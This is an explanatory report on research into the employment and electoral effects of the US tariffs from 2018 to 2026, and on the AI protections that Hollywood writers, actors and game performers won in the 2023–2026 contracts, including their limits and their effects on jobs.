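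They then compared how the share of adults with a job changed in more and less exposed zones, using monthly data through 2023. They allowed for each zone's region, mix of industries and earlier trend, and for how hard the pandemic hit it. The table gives the effect at average exposure, in percentage points.

| Effect on the share of adults with a job | Through 2019 | Through 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| American import tariffs | +0.05 | +0.07 |
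| Foreign retaliation | −0.07 | −0.014 |
| Farm subsidies | +0.01 | +0.003 |

The estimated effects of import tariffs on jobs are statistically indistinguishable from zero. In a zone with 100,000 working-age adults, the estimate for 2023 is 70 extra jobs, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of about 90 to a gain of about 230. Even a gain of 230 would be small next to the 1,400 manufacturing jobs that a heavily exposed zone had lost to China. The estimated extra jobs are in services, with no gain in manufacturing.

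Retaliatory tariffs did clear damage at first, especially to crop production, transportation and business services, but employment in the places they hit had mostly recovered by 2023. The subsidies had a measurable positive effect in both periods, though they look tiny in the table because most zones received almost nothing.

A comparison of places could miss new factories in towns that had none before, so Autor and colleagues also looked at national employment by industry. They found that employment had not grown faster in protected industries than in others.

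### Tariffs on other factories' materials

A tariff on steel protects steelworkers but raises costs for every factory that buys steel. Flaaen and Pierce, economists at the Federal Reserve Board, separated the two effects by measuring, for each industry, the share of the American market that newly taxed imports had supplied, the share of its costs that came from newly taxed materials, and the share of its output that faced retaliatory tariffs abroad.

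Appliance makers faced protection from imports, tariffs on their inputs and foreign retaliation at the same time. By September 2018, the new tariffs covered imports that supplied 18% of the American appliance market and inputs that made up 4.4% of appliance makers' costs, while retaliatory tariffs covered exports equal to 4.7% of their output. Marginal Revolution's *Tariffs Hurt Manufacturing* (2024) reports that Whirlpool expected the washing-machine tariffs to be great for its profits, but then found that the metal tariffs raised its costs.

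In their original paper, Flaaen and Pierce found that employment was 1.4% lower in an industry at the 75th percentile of exposure on all three measures than in one at the 25th. Protection raised employment by 0.3%, while higher input costs lowered it by 1.1% and retaliation by 0.7%. In an updated presentation of *Disentangling the Effects of the 2018-2019 Tariffs*, Flaaen and Pierce (2025) put the total effect at −2.6%, or about 320,000 jobs, mainly because they now estimate a larger loss from input costs.

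The figure of 320,000 is uncertain because, as with the China shock, comparing more and less exposed industries cannot show what happened to all of them together. It also covers only the short run. Autor and colleagues found that estimates of effects along supply chains varied considerably with the statistical model used. A worker who lost a factory job because of steel prices might also have found a service job nearby, and an industry comparison would count that as a loss while a local one would not. There was probably a net loss of manufacturing jobs in 2019, though its size is uncertain, and neither team found a substantial gain.

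Politics may have made the input-cost problem worse. Flaaen and Pierce mention reports that the administration deliberately taxed materials and parts first to spare consumers. If so, it limited the price increases voters would see in shops but raised costs for the factories it wanted to help.

### Did protected industries buy machines instead?

The tariffs reduced imports from the countries they targeted. The industry estimates in *Help for the Heartland?* imply that goods from other countries, particularly low-wage Asian ones, made up for about 30% of the decline. This shift to other foreign suppliers limited how much business came back to American factories.

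Industries protected by tariffs had higher sales revenue in 2018 and 2019. About half of the increase came from higher prices and the rest from selling more goods. An industry with average protection spent roughly 2.6% more on machinery than one with no protection, but its payroll rose by less than 0.1%. Autor and colleagues interpret this as a shift from labor toward capital.

Protection may therefore have encouraged automation. Firms could have used the higher profits to buy equipment, and those bringing work back from low-wage countries would have had a strong reason to employ as few American workers as possible. But machinery spending includes both robots that replace welders and extra presses that need operators, and the estimate is less precise through 2023. If spending on machines that replace workers was common, tariffs reduced job losses from imports but increased job losses from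 automation.

### Votes without jobs

The tariffs were much better at winning votes. Autor and colleagues used the same exposure scores to compare Trump's share of the two-party vote in 2020 and 2024 with his share in 2016. At average exposure, import tariffs raised his share by 0.81 percentage points. Retaliation lowered it by only 0.07 points, and farm subsidies raised it by 0.04. People in protected zones also expressed more support for the tariffs and became less likely to call themselves Democrats.

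They calculate that Trump would have lost Michigan and Wisconsin in 2024 without the trade war. He would still have won the presidency, but by about 4,000 votes in Pennsylvania. The 95% confidence interval for the import-tariff effect runs from about 0.1 to 1.5 points, so the state results are only illustrative. The method also misses anything that affected every zone equally, such as anger at higher prices nationwide. Earlier studies found that retaliation reduced the Republican vote in the 2018 midterms, before many of the tariffs had taken effect.

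Two tests did not support one possible explanation, that voters wrongly believed the tariffs had made them better off. Residents of protected zones were no more likely than others to report that their household income had risen, and people in protected states did not search for tariffs online more often. These tests are indirect, since someone whose pay has not changed may still expect a factory to open next year.

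Another explanation is that voters valued the confrontation with China for its own sake. In an August 2019 poll, 80% of Republican voters supported the tariffs, although 60% agreed that American consumers paid for them. More than a third of Republicans thought the tariffs hurt the United States more than China.

Autor and colleagues add that the trade war raised the Republican vote by 1.07 points in zones with a large earlier China shock and by 0.46 points elsewhere. They take this as a sign that voters with worse past losses gave more credit for the tariffs. But by their own figures, the harder-hit zones also received a little more than twice as much tariff protection (0.075 against 0.032), which is enough to account for the whole gap. Voters there may not have reacted more strongly to a given amount of protection.

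Whatever the motive, these votes weaken the balancing loop, in which pressure on the government continues until displacement falls. If voters reward a tariff when a president announces it, the president gains little more from checking whether it saves jobs and may lose support by replacing it with a policy that would. The tariff can then last a long time without slowing displacement.

### The tariffs of 2025 and 2026

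In April 2025 Trump announced tariffs on most countries and promised that "jobs and factories will come roaring back." He imposed many of these tariffs under a 1977 law about national emergencies. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the law did not authorize them. ABC News' *Trump administration races to rebuild US tariff wall* (2026) describes the administration's race to replace them. The ruling left in place separate tariffs on steel, aluminum and cars, which Trump had imposed under a national-security law.

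Trump first imposed a 10% tariff under a law that allows it for only 150 days. As it was about to expire in July, he imposed tariffs of 10% to 12.5% on 60 countries, according to Wiseman and Anderson (2026) in *Trump imposes double-digit tariffs on dozens of countries*. He used the same 1974 provision he had used against China in 2018, this time on the grounds of forced labor, as Datoc (2026) explains in *Trump reimposes new tariffs on 60 countries based on forced labor laws*. This kept a 10% minimum tariff on most major trading partners. Bloomberg's *Trump extends 10% tariff baseline in broad use of trade powers* (2026) notes that the policy was unpopular at home, so the electoral reward for tariffs on China may not extend to broader tariffs.

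A president acting alone can impose tariffs within months, but a court can remove them almost as fast. That matters for jobs because a factory takes years to build and pay for itself, so a company deciding in 2026 whether to build one had to guess which tariffs would still exist when it opened.

*The Short-Run Employment Effects of the 2025 U.S. Tariffs* (Hu, Lachowska and Mathew, 2026) compared job growth across 57 industries before and after the tariffs rose in March 2025. It found no statistically significant effect from either protection or higher input costs. Within manufacturing, protection was associated with more jobs and higher input costs with fewer. These associations nearly offset each other because the industries that got the most protection also tended to pay the most for materials. With only 18 manufacturing industries and data that end in December 2025, the study could easily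 have missed a moderate effect in either direction. It also leaves out foreign retaliation.

Manufacturing employment began to rise again in 2026. Reason's *On Liberation Day, Trump Promised a Manufacturing Boom* (2026) reported that manufacturing had lost 89,000 jobs between April 2025 and February 2026, based on the official figures at the time. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) now dates the low point to December 2025. Its *The Employment Situation* (2026), published on December 4, puts manufacturing employment 117,000 above that low, including a gain of 13,000 in November.

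Chinn (2026), in *A Manufacturing Employment Recovery?*, doubts that the recovery is as strong as the official total suggests. The payroll company ADP's separate count is essentially flat, and even the official data show very little recovery among production workers. If Chinn is right, most of the new jobs have gone to people such as engineers and managers rather than to the kind of worker Chinese imports displaced.

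Even if the official total is correct and tariffs caused the whole increase, 117,000 jobs would be only 6% to 8% of the manufacturing jobs lost to China between 2000 and 2007. The tariffs probably did not cause all of it. Makers of semiconductors and other electronic components, which added 3,000 jobs in November, also benefit from heavy spending on AI. Furniture makers, which the China shock hit especially hard, lost 3,000 jobs that month.

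### The case for tariffs

Job creation was only one of the administration's aims. AEI's *How Many Manufacturing Jobs Will Trump's Tariffs Create, and at What Cost?* lists four others: smaller trade deficits, retaliation for unfair practices, bargaining power and revenue. The 2018 metal tariffs also had a national-security purpose. A country that cannot make its own steel or electronics could be helpless if a war cut off its suppliers, and many people would accept higher prices to avoid that. The employment studies do not count against this argument, because a highly automated steel mill with a few dozen workers would serve national security as well as one with thousands. Tariffs could therefore improve national security and still do little for displaced workers.

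Protected industries had still not begun to hire more by 2023, even though Biden kept the 2018 tariffs. Supporters can also say that five years is too short a test, because companies need time to find sites, train workers and switch suppliers, and may at first have doubted that the tariffs would last. The pandemic makes those years hard to interpret, but earlier tariffs also had poor results. In a review of American industrial policy from 1970 to 2020, cited by AEI, Gary Clyde Hufbauer and Eujin Jung found that tariffs mostly failed to create industries that could compete in world markets, and cost consumers a great deal for each job.

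The argument for tariffs as a bargaining tool is harder to reconcile with the promise of jobs. A tariff is useful in bargaining if the government is willing to remove it in exchange for a concession, such as better access to a foreign market, but a company will build a factory in response to a tariff only if it expects the tariff to stay. A successful negotiation could still create jobs in export industries, but those jobs may be far from the towns that lost their factories.

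### Paying displaced workers instead

The United States already had a program for workers who lost their jobs to imports, Trade Adjustment Assistance, which Congress created in 1962. Groups of workers could apply to the Labor Department and, if it agreed that trade had caused their job losses, get retraining and longer unemployment benefits. The program did not slow displacement, and was never meant to, but it could have reduced the harm.

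Trade Adjustment Assistance reached few people during the China shock. In *The China Syndrome*, Autor, Dorn and Hanson estimated that an extra $1,000 of Chinese imports per worker raised government payments by about $58 per person in the affected area. Only 23 cents of that came from the program. Far more came from medical benefits and from retirement and disability insurance, which helped people get by but mostly did not help them find work.

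The program seems to have worked fairly well for the workers it accepted. The economist Benjamin Hyman compared workers whose applications happened to go to lenient investigators with those whose applications went to strict ones. Workers who received help earned about $50,000 more in total over the next ten years, although their yearly advantage had disappeared by the end of that period. Congress let the program's authority to accept new groups of workers lapse in July 2022, while the tariffs on China remained in force.

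Farmers fared better. Their payments began within months of China's retaliation, required no proof of individual job loss and totaled more than $23 billion. Autor and colleagues found that these subsidies raised both local employment and the Republican vote. The subsidies were the only part of the 2018–2019 trade policy that measurably increased employment. A similar sum might have done less for factory towns, because paying farmers to keep producing is easier than finding new work for a laid-off machinist.

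## The Hollywood strikes of 2023 and the AI terms they won

In 2023 American screenwriters and actors went on strike and won rules on AI before it had taken much of their work. The writers' AI terms took effect less than a year after the release of ChatGPT, the chatbot that made the threat to them obvious, whereas tariffs on China had taken more than sixteen years to arrive. Most of the terms that writers and actors won make AI more expensive to use or require someone's consent, and only a few forbid anything.

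The Writers Guild of America (WGA) consists of two allied unions, based in Los Angeles and New York, that bargain together for film and television writers. SAG-AFTRA represents actors and other performers, including background actors. Both negotiate with the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producers (AMPTP), which bargains for the major studios, television networks and streaming services.

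The writers stopped work on May 2, 2023. Vice reported that their strike ended on September 27, after 148 days. The actors walked out on July 14 and stayed out for 118 days. The two strikes overlapped for 75 days. According to LAEDC's *Memo on the WGA and SAG-AFTRA Strikes* (2023), both unions had not been on strike at the same time since 1960.

### What the unions wanted besides AI rules

The 2023 dispute was mostly about streaming, and AI became an issue late. Henerson (2026) recalls in the WGA's magazine that studios were already looking for ways to get more work out of fewer writers when ChatGPT appeared in late 2022.

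Writers and actors receive residuals, which are payments for reuse of their work, such as reruns. Streaming services had paid fixed residuals, even for hit shows. The writers' new contract added a bonus for any series or film that at least 20% of a service's American subscribers watch within 90 days, according to the WGA's summary. On the largest services, the bonus is $16,415 for a one-hour episode. The actors won a streaming fund of $40 million a year, according to Project Casting. They also got an immediate 7% raise, compared with the 11% they had asked for and the 5% the writers had accepted (DLA Piper, 2023).

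The writers also won minimum staffing for writers' rooms, the groups that plan and write a television series. A season of 7 to 12 episodes now needs at least five writers, and a longer one needs at least six. The rule does not mention AI, but it may protect writing jobs from AI better than the AI terms do, because a studio whose writers become twice as fast still has to hire the minimum number. The one large exception is a series in which a single writer writes every episode.

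### Why the studios gave way

Studios could not replace the skills of writers and actors during a strike. While only the writers were out, studios could in principle keep filming finished scripts. Once the actors joined them, most scripted production had to stop, so each union's strike made the other's more costly to the studios.

A single contract with the AMPTP also prevented the kind of undercutting that had defeated the Nottinghamshire knitters. The largest studios all accepted the same terms at once, so none could gain an advantage over the others by rejecting the AI rules. SAG-AFTRA presses smaller producers to accept its terms by forbidding its members to work for companies that have not signed. Companies that can do without union members can still avoid the rules.

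The strikes took time to hurt the studios financially. In August 2023, Hagy reported in *Warner Bros. says the Hollywood strikes saved it $100 million last quarter* (2023) that the company had gained in the short run, because a studio spends less when it isn't filming. A month later, the company cut its earnings forecast by $500 million, according to Confino (2023) in *Hollywood’s strikes are bulldozing the economy to the tune of 17,000 jobs*. A shorter strike might therefore have put little financial pressure on the company.

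Public support may have helped too. Casting Networks' *What You Need to Know About the New SAG-AFTRA Agreement* says public opinion widely favored the actors and probably helped persuade the studios that they were losing. But Casting Networks is a website for people in the casting business, and the cut in Warner's forecast is firmer evidence of pressure.

The studios may also have given up less than it seemed when they agreed to the AI terms. In 2023 no AI system could write a usable feature script unaided. American copyright law protects only works with a human author, so a studio that filmed a purely AI-written script risked owning less of the result. The writers' contract addresses this risk by letting companies reject any use of AI that could weaken their copyright. Some of the studios' later restraint in using AI would probably have happened without a strike.

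### What the strikes cost

Fortune (2023) put the economic loss at an estimated $6 billion and the number of people out of work in the hundreds of thousands. The loss figure is rough, and No Film School's *Hollywood Strikes Have Cost California's Economy $3 Billion* points out that early estimates were based on the 2007–08 writers' strike, when actors kept working.

Much of the loss fell on people who couldn't vote on the strikes and weren't covered by the settlement. TheWrap's *Six Months of Strikes* describes a North Hollywood prop house whose monthly revenue fell from about $150,000 to $10,000, and which laid off all 14 of its employees. CNN (2023) reported that New York State lost 17,000 hires because 11 major productions were disrupted.

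Strikers had to pay rent without a paycheck. Kevin Klowden of the Milken Institute, an economic think tank, told LAist that higher housing costs put them under more pressure than strikers had faced in 2007–08, and wondered how many people would leave the business for good. The studios could wait for some strikers to run out of money, so the unions' leverage depended on how long their members could hold out.

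### What the AI terms do

The WGA (2023) and SAG-AFTRA (2023) published the full text of their agreements. The table sorts the main AI terms by how they affect a studio that wants to use the technology. A digital replica is a computer-made likeness or voice of a real, identifiable performer. A synthetic performer is an AI-generated character that is not the likeness of a particular real performer.

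| Term | Effect on the studio |
|---|---|
| AI text is not "literary material" | Raises the price, since AI text cannot lower a writer's minimum fee |
| No writer has to use AI to write | Bans the requirement; requires the writer's and the company's consent for use |
| Company must disclose AI text it gives a writer | Information only |
| Writers' rights over AI training | Neither banned nor priced; both sides keep their legal claims |
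| Digital replicas of actors | Requires consent and usually sets a price |
| Replicas in place of required background actors | Banned |
| Synthetic performers in human roles | Notice to the union, then bargaining over payment, "if any" |

In Article 72 of the writers' contract, the companies agree that AI is not a person and so cannot be a writer. Pay and screen credit depend on who wrote what. When a writer adapts a novel, the novel is credited too, and the writer earns less than one who invents the story. The article also bars companies from treating AI text like the novel when they determine a writer's pay and credit.

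A writer who wants to use AI needs the company's permission. The company cannot make a writer use a program such as ChatGPT to write, but it can require programs for other purposes, such as checking a script for plagiarism. It must also meet the WGA at least twice a year, if the guild asks, to discuss its current and planned uses of AI. The meetings don't themselves restrict AI use, but they could help writers react sooner to new uses.

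One of the guild's original demands was that nobody use members' scripts to train AI, according to the law firm McGuireWoods. The guild did not win this ban, but the contract leaves the question open and preserves the guild's right to argue that such training is illegal.

The actors' rules are more detailed, and Axios' *Actors get AI compensation in historic contract* (2023) reported that they went further on AI compensation than the writers' and directors' deals. A producer who wants to scan an actor must normally give 48 hours' notice and get the actor's signature on a separate consent clause, and must count the session as work time. The producer must get consent again to use the replica in new scenes, with a "reasonably specific description" of the use. A studio that builds a replica from existing footage of an actor it has not hired must also get consent and negotiate a fee, for which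 the contract sets no minimum.

A studio that uses a replica of an actor it has hired must usually pay what the actor would have earned in person. If it hires a supporting actor for one day and uses a replica in scenes that would have taken another four, it owes five days' pay. The studio can still save on crew, sets and travel for those four days, so makeup artists and camera operators may lose work, and the actors' contract does not protect them.

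A studio does not have to pay this price if the actor's existing fee would have covered the additional days, or if the actor belongs to the contract's highest pay category. The studio itself estimates how many days the actor would have worked, though it must do so in good faith and by objective criteria.

The contract places much weaker limits on synthetic performers. A studio has to notify SAG-AFTRA when it uses one in a human role that a union member would otherwise have played, and then bargain in good faith. The contract sets no minimum payment and gives the union no veto. It requires an actor's consent only when someone prompts the AI with the actor's name and a facial feature, and that feature is recognizable in the result.

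### Example: an AI story and a rewritten middle

A studio making a $40 million film for a streaming service might generate the story with AI and hire a writer to turn it into a full script. If a person had written the story, the studio could pay the writer for the script alone. Because AI produced it, the studio must tell the writer that it did and pay at least the minimum for a story and script together, so using AI does not lower the minimum fee. The WGA's summary gives that minimum as $100,000 for streaming films with budgets of $30 million or more.

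The studio then decides that the middle of the writer's draft is weak and has AI rewrite it. If it gives the new pages to a second writer to improve, it must disclose that AI wrote them. The second writer is still revising a script that a person wrote, so the studio would apparently owe only the usual minimum for a rewrite. Using AI has not increased what the studio owes, and it may have shortened the second writer's job.

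The rules are less clear if the studio films the AI pages without giving them to another writer. Article 72 does not expressly forbid this, but it establishes that such pages are not literary material and that AI is not a writer. The WGA told members in its summary that AI "can't write or rewrite literary material," which sounds like a ban. The guild could argue that Article 72 amounts to one, but an arbitrator might disagree.

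The studio can also lawfully buy less writing or pay less for it, because Article 72 protects the minimum price of each writing job but does not guarantee the number of jobs. It could use AI to test ten story ideas and commission a script for only one, or allow a writer to work with AI and order fewer rewrites. It could also make a lower offer to a writer who used to earn well above the minimum.

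### Example: a background actor's second day

Background actors have the clearest protection against replacement. Producers in Los Angeles and other western areas must hire 85 background actors on union terms for a feature film, or 25 for television, before they can use anyone else, according to SAG-AFTRA's *Background Actors Contracts Digest* (2024). If a scene needs fewer people, producers hire only that many. The contract forbids studios from using digital replicas in place of these hires.

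Suppose a restaurant scene in a feature film has 12 diners and takes two days to shoot. The studio wants to scan the diners on Monday and use the scans in their place on Tuesday. It can scan them if they consent, and it doesn't have to pay them extra because they are already at work. But it must still hire 12 people for Tuesday. At SAG-AFTRA's published basic rate of $216 a day for July 2024 to June 2025, hiring the diners for both days costs $5,184 before overtime, with or without the scans.

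For a stadium scene with 500 spectators, by contrast, the studio must hire 85 people, for $18,360 a day, and can fill the other 415 seats digitally. At union rates, those 415 people would have cost $89,640 a day. The real saving is smaller, because nonunion extras often cost less and studios had already been copying crowds digitally for years. The contract does not restrict the older technique of "tiling," which repeats footage of a small group to fill a larger space.

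If the studio wanted to reuse one of the replicas in its next film, it would need new consent from the person depicted, which it cannot get when it first hires them. It would also have to negotiate a fee of at least a day's pay. If it gave the replica a speaking part in the original film, it would owe an actor's rate for each day the part would have taken to film.

The strike also raised the number of background actors that western productions must hire. SAG-AFTRA projected in its list of *TV/Theatrical Contracts* gains that this would add 10,700 days of union background work a year, equivalent to about 41 people working five days a week all year. Some of those days would have gone to nonunion extras anyway, so the number of jobs saved is probably lower.

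### Criticism and the unions' replies

Some actors thought the right to refuse a scan would mean little if they could lose the job for refusing. A statement that Screen Daily printed during the ratification vote called the deal a "Faustian bargain" because employers could demand consent as a condition of employment. SAG-AFTRA's bulletin *A.I. Consent* (2024) acknowledges to members that producers may refuse to hire someone who declines. The union argued that producers had already been doing this less openly, and that actors would now learn about the scan in time to decide whether they wanted the job.

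The right to refuse a scan helps actors with other offers much more than those who need the work. A star can refuse and keep the part, but a background actor who refuses may lose the day's pay. The hiring minimum for background actors is therefore more valuable to them than the right of consent, because it applies even if they all agree to be scanned.

Critics also worried about the exceptions. Backstage's *Breaking Down the SAG-AFTRA/AMPTP Deal Summary* pointed out that studios can do nearly anything in postproduction, and train synthetic performers on actors' past work, without consent. SAG-AFTRA's *Digital Replicas 101* explains that the postproduction exceptions exist so that producers can make ordinary fixes, such as adjusting an actor's lips to match a foreign language. On training, the studios had promised only to keep discussing whether actors should be paid. Fran Drescher, the union's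 president, called the terms "the most progressive AI protections ever written." She and the critics could both be right, since hardly any earlier protections existed.

Other actors feared that "reasonably specific" would let producers describe their plans vaguely. SAG-AFTRA said it was confident an arbitrator would require a specific description. Neither side could cite a ruling on the clause because it had only just taken effect.

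The term on synthetic performers was the weakest. DLA Piper called the studios' ability to create them a key area the deal did not address. Backstage's *Unpacking SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Regulations* noted that nobody yet knew what "good faith" bargaining would look like. A studio could bargain honestly, offer nothing and go ahead. The actors' 2026 contract narrowed this gap, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA’s New AI Protections*.

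Limited remedies weaken even the stronger terms. If a studio breaks the rules on actors' replicas or synthetic performers, an arbitrator can award only money, and cannot order the film pulled from theaters or a scene removed. A studio with a large budget could therefore go without a principal actor's consent and pay damages instead, unless the damages or the bad publicity were severe.

The writers' deal drew a simpler complaint, that it still let studios use AI at all. John Rogers, a WGA board member, defended the terms to LAist, stressing that studios could not treat AI text like a book to be adapted. He said the guild had left room for uses that writers might later want, such as research. The guild protected writers' pay and credit rather than keeping AI out of the industry. Its contract ran until May 1, 2026, so both sides would have to reconsider the terms within three years, by which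 time AI would be able to write much better scripts.

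## Hollywood since the strikes: AI use, jobs and the 2026 contracts

Los Angeles County had over a third fewer film and television jobs in 2025 than at the 2022 peak. AI seems to have caused few of these losses, so they are not evidence that the AI terms in the 2023 contracts failed. But any jobs those terms saved would be hard to detect within such a large decline. In 2026 the writers', actors' and directors' unions all kept their 2023 AI terms, and the actors' union strengthened its terms considerably. All three signed four-year contracts, which makes another strike unlikely before 2030.

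### Why the jobs disappeared

*LA Film Industry Faces Crisis* (Hall, 2026) cites a county study that found an average of 92,454 film and television jobs in 2025. That was 36.3% below the 2022 peak, which implies a loss of about 53,000 jobs. It was also 21.3% below 2019, so the decline was more than a return to normal after an unusually busy year.

The end of the streaming boom accounts for much of the decline. Streaming services had competed for subscribers by ordering large numbers of shows, and the number of American streaming series rose from 260 in 2019 to 539 in 2022. By 2025 it had fallen to 414, a drop of 23%. If employment in the county had fallen by the same percentage, the county would have lost about 34,000 jobs, which leaves another 19,000 job losses unexplained.

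Production moving away could explain the rest. The county's share of streaming series fell by about a third, from 34.6% in 2019 to 23.6% in 2025. If its share of all film and television work has fallen by just 17% since 2022, that would account for the other 19,000 jobs. This calculation is rough, because series differ in size and many of the jobs are in films or network television, but it leaves no large job loss that only AI could explain.

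Some of the work went abroad. The Labor Heritage Foundation's *Hollywood Unions Warn U.S. Film & TV Production Is On The Brink* (2026) summarizes a study of the major studios' casts and crews. The share working on television episodes filmed at least partly in the United States fell from 86% to 58%, and the share for films from 72% to 43%. The unions that commissioned the study were pressing Congress for a federal tax incentive, so they had a reason to stress foreign competition. But the Milken Institute (2025) also lists a strong dollar and competing incentives among the pressures on Hollywood.

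The strikes caused a sharp but probably temporary drop in employment. Entertainment employment in Los Angeles fell 17% during the strikes, according to an Otis College finding reported by the Los Angeles Times (2024). Jobs lost only because filming had stopped should have come back when it resumed, but on-location filming fell from 23,480 shoot days in 2024 to 19,694 in 2025, according to FilmLA's *Rising California Film & TV Tax Credit Productions Signal Growing Industry Momentum*. (A shoot day is one crew's permission to film on location for up to 24 hours, so the count excludes work on soundstages.) Otis College judged the end of the streaming boom a more lasting threat to jobs than the strikes.

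On-location filming in Los Angeles kept falling in 2026, though more slowly. *Los Angeles On-Location Filming Drops Again by 4.8% in Q3* (Fuster, 2026) reports 4,171 shoot days in the third quarter, nearly 29% below the five-year average. Filming fell despite an expanded state tax credit, which by then supported 40% of on-location filming for scripted shows and films.

The 2023 contracts could have driven work away by making union productions more expensive. If so, scripted shows should have declined more than reality shows, which mostly do without guild writers. The evidence is mixed. In the last quarter of 2025, shoot days were 66% below their five-year average for comedies, 49.7% below for reality shows and 43.3% below for dramas. The tax credit complicates the comparison because it helped scripted shows in particular. But Fuster (2026), in *Los Angeles On-Location Production Sinks 12%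 Despite New Tax Credits*, blames the decline in the second quarter of 2026 on reality television leaving Los Angeles, which union AI rules are unlikely to explain.

### Where studios used AI

The best-known uses of AI since the strikes have mostly affected visual effects and voices, not leading roles or finished scripts. In July 2025 Netflix's co-chief executive, Ted Sarandos, told investors that AI had produced a shot of a building collapsing for the Argentine series *El Eternauta* ten times faster than ordinary visual effects would have. He added that the series could not otherwise have afforded the shot. If so, AI displaced little work on that series, but a studio that can make such shots cheaply may order fewer from effects artists for its next series.

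In September 2024 the studio Lionsgate agreed to let the AI company Runway train a custom video model on its film and television library. Lionsgate wanted to use the model for planning scenes and for post-production, which employ storyboard artists and effects artists. The makers of *The Brutalist* (2024) used AI much more narrowly, to correct their lead actors' Hungarian pronunciation, and the actors kept their jobs.

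Studios choose which uses to publicize, so these examples are weak evidence of how common AI has become. A studio may boast to investors about savings from AI but has good reason to keep quiet about using it to develop scripts. Article 72 of the writers' contract requires disclosure only when a company gives AI-generated text to a writer.

Visual effects artists had much weaker protection than actors, and many had no union contract. Film crews and animation artists won their own AI terms in 2024, but these relied mainly on notice and consultation, and some of the Animation Guild's negotiators urged members to reject the deal as too weak. CVL Economics, a consulting firm that later worked on the Los Angeles County study, surveyed 300 entertainment executives and managers for a January 2024 report whose sponsors included the Animation Guild. Three-quarters of them said that AI had already helped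 to eliminate, reduce or combine jobs in their divisions. The result shows that displacement had begun but not how large it was, because a manager's "yes" could mean one job or fifty.

These workers also faced threats besides AI. Technicolor, which owned the effects company MPC, collapsed in February 2025, and effects artists there lost work. Technicolor's management blamed several things, including a drop in orders after the writers' strike, which had won those artists nothing.

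So AI spread faster where contracts were weak. This may be because the 2023 terms worked, but the same pattern could have appeared if they had no effect, because AI could produce a few seconds of collapsing masonry before it could generate a lead performance. *El Eternauta* was made in Argentina, where the American contracts would hardly have mattered.

Dubbing shows a limit of protecting jobs by requiring consent. The 2023 actors' contract let a studio use an actor's digital replica to translate a performance into another language without the actor's consent. According to the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026), studios will need that consent for films and shows that begin shooting from July 2027. But the German or Brazilian actor who loses the dubbing work has no say under the American contract.

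Public complaints sometimes curbed AI use faster than any contract. In late 2025 Amazon posted AI-generated English dubs of several Japanese animated titles, including *Banana Fish*. Viewers and voice actors mocked the dubs, and Amazon took some down within days. Their poor quality made them easy to withdraw, and a better dub might have drawn fewer complaints.

### The video game strike of 2024–2025

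SAG-AFTRA's video game performers, who supply voices and recorded movement, went on strike in July 2024. They had settled most other issues with the large game companies but could not agree on AI. The union suspended the strike in June 2025 after 320 days, nearly three times the length of the film actors' strike.

Game performers had less leverage than film actors because a game takes years to make, and its programmers and artists could keep working for months without performers. The strike also exempted many games already in production, and companies could hire nonunion or foreign voices. The union tried to exploit competition among developers by offering interim agreements that included its AI terms, which let developers who signed keep using union performers while their rivals could not. Many smaller developers signed, but the largest companies refused.

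About 95% of those voting approved the contract in July 2025. It requires consent and disclosure when a company uses a performer's digital replica, and it lets performers suspend their consent during a strike. Without that right, a company with a stock of replicas could have generated new dialogue while those performers were on strike, which would have made the next strike even less effective than this one.

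A dispute during the strike showed again that consent may not protect the person whose job is at risk. In May 2025 the game *Fortnite* introduced a Darth Vader who talked with players in an AI version of James Earl Jones's voice. Jones had died the year before, and his family had agreed to this use, but their consent did not protect the other actors who had voiced Vader in games for years. SAG-AFTRA filed a charge with the National Labor Relations Board, alleging that an affiliate of *Fortnite*'s maker had replaced union performers' work without first bargaining over it.

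### Tilly Norwood

Tilly Norwood is a synthetic performer in the form of a young woman. Her creator, Eline Van der Velden of the London company Particle6, said in September 2025 that talent agents were interested in representing the character. Norwood had appeared in little more than a short comedy sketch, but many actors were furious. SAG-AFTRA said that Norwood "is not an actor" and objected that AI companies had trained such characters on performers' work without permission or payment. Van der Velden replied that Norwood was a creative work, not a replacement for a person.

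The union also reminded producers that its contract required them to give notice and bargain before using a synthetic performer. Particle6 was not a major studio and had not put Norwood in a major studio's film, so what that bargaining would involve was never tested.

The row over Norwood still influenced the next contract. TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Contract With Over 91% Approval* describes synthetic performers as a contentious topic in Hollywood after Norwood's appearance. On May 2, 2026, seven months after the row began, SAG-AFTRA reached a new agreement with stricter rules on synthetic performers. Apparently, few actors had lost jobs to them by then.

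### What the 2026 contracts changed

The table compares the main AI terms in the two rounds of bargaining.

| Issue | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic performers | Notice and bargaining | Must also add "significant additional value" |
| Replicas made without a scan | Coverage open to dispute | Same rules as for scans |
| Replicas made outside an actor's job on the film | Fee open to negotiation | At least a day's pay, plus residuals where an actor would earn them |
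| Replicas during a strike | No specific ban | Banned where the actor could refuse both consent and work |
| Scripts licensed for AI training | No notice required | Notice and, on request, discussion |
| AI-generated footage | A person must do directors' work | Director also controls the footage |
| Length of contract | Three years | Four years |

The rule on synthetic performers is the largest change. Producers state that they do not intend to put one in a human role unless it adds "significant additional value" to the film or show. They have to show that it adds this value over both a live actor and an actor's digital replica. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, SAG-AFTRA's chief negotiator, told TheWrap that replicas and synthetic performers can do much the same things, but a studio has to pay the actor whose replica it uses. Studios will therefore find it hard to justify a synthetic performer by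 what it can do on screen.

The clause's weak point is that the agreement does not define "value." Suppose a studio generates a shopkeeper for one scene to save $10,000. If an arbitrator counts savings as value to the film, nearly any synthetic performer could pass the test, but hardly any in a small role would pass if only the film's quality counts. RedShark News' *No more strikes?* reports that critics inside the union thought the test too vague to hold and expected studios to probe its limits. No arbitrator's ruling on the clause appears to be public yet.

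The new remedy makes it riskier for studios to break the rule. If an arbitrator could award at most the $2,000 an actor would have earned as the shopkeeper, the studio could break the rule, pay that amount and still keep most of its savings. Under the 2026 contract, the union can seek more than the actor would have earned. The arbitrator still doesn't have to award more, so the strength of the deterrent depends on what arbitrators award in early cases.

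The definition of a synthetic performer also leaves out any character with a human voice. A studio could generate a shopkeeper's face and body and pay an actor only to speak the lines. The actor would then work perhaps an hour in a recording booth instead of a day on set.

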